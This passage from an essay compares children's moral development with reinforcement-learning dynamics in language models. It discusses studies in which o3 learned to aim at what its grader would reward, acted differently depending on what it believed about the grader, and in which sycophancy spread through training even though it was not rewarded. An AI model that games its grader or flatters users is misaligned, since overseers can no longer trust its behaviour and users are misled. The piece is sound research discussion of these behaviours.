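The tendency isn't universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about generalizing from o3 to other trained networks.

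### Why traits spread during training

A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be how much more likely the answer becomes after one step of training. If each answer keeps the same score for the trait, the change in its average level T is:

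ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training makes each of these 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The share of answers that flatter then rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not the grader scores flattery.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Agreeing with the user had often led to reward, so training reinforced it along with correct answers.

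The equation also implies that training can't strengthen a trait that never appears. Likewise, if an infant never showed concern or tried to comfort anyone, a mother's smile would have nothing to reinforce. In a network, pretraining has to supply the first examples, which may be why a modest number of documents about well-behaved AI made such a difference.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes a network more likely to seek reward, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit that suits one task gets no reward on the next.

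Childhood is varied too, so by this reasoning children should learn to seek adults' approval, and many do. But children also find some things rewarding that adults don't control, such as a friend's company, so pleasing adults isn't the only strategy that works across situations.

### Children who obey only when watched

The o3 result resembles Kochanska's distinction between committed compliance, in which a child adopts the mother's aim, and obedience that lasts only while she keeps up the pressure. Good behavior under supervision can have different causes, and researchers must vary the supervision to tell them apart. Kochanska's team sent the mother out of the room, while Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader.

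But the children who obeyed only under pressure seldom had a plan for pleasing anyone. They got bored with tidying or wanted the toy. The late version of o3 worked out what would score well and did it, which is more like a child who has learned exactly what earns praise. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, which kept following its prediction of approval after its caregiver left, also closely resembles that child.

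The mother who rewards a child is also the person whose wishes the child should respect. In the o3 experiment, these roles belonged to different parties, and the model sided with the one that gave the reward. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, agrees that the grader in a model's reasoning can't be identified with a real person "who claps or frowns". A toddler who tidies up to please its mother may come to care about her rules because it cares about her, but a model has no such relationship with a scoring program.

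The trends over time also differ. Children generally come to rely less on supervision as they grow up, but o3 became more attentive to its grader as training went on. That isn't surprising, since o3 kept receiving rewards throughout training, while parents eventually stop praising a child for leaving the forbidden toys alone.

Models adjust to whoever they think is judging them, like children who behave differently with each parent. Puria notes that models tend to follow automated graders to the letter, and that this habit seems partly confined to such graders. Removing a model's general knowledge of graders to break the habit might instead spread it to work that people judge, because the model would no longer associate it with graders in particular.

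### Whether children are evidence about networks

Those who take human development as evidence about AI need only hold that the one process known to have produced human values deserves attention, not that a network is like a child in every way. Some of Pope and Turner's ideas also seem useful for networks. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026), which draws on Turner's work, proposes describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts activate and that training makes more or less influential. This is close to the idea of a shard, and it fits a model that endorses a charter in conversation but ignores it when choosing ships.

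Betley recommends this language because it may match how training changes a network, not because children work the same way, so the idea could be right about networks even if it is wrong about children. Similarly, the equation Soubki and colleagues use applies to both birds and language models, but the tail feathers of widowbirds, one of their examples, are not evidence about honesty.

Skeptics can point out that the best explanations of children's moral motivation start with something networks lack. If moral lessons motivate children only because of the concern they show at three months, their fear of a parent's anger or their love for their mother, then evidence from children shows only what happens when such feelings are present. Psychopathy would be a better guide to what happens without them, but even psychopathic offenders, unlike networks, grew up with bodies, needs and families.

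This objection is strong against expecting a network to become good simply by learning what good is, but weaker against using children to decide what to test, because the experiments with documents and graders found that models, too, can know a standard without following it. To find out whether early concern for others leads agents to follow the standards they know, researchers could train two groups of agents from scratch in a world where they can hurt each other, and give only one group a stake in each other's welfare. They could then check whether both groups learn which acts do harm, and whether the agents with that stake still avoid those acts when they would gain from them.
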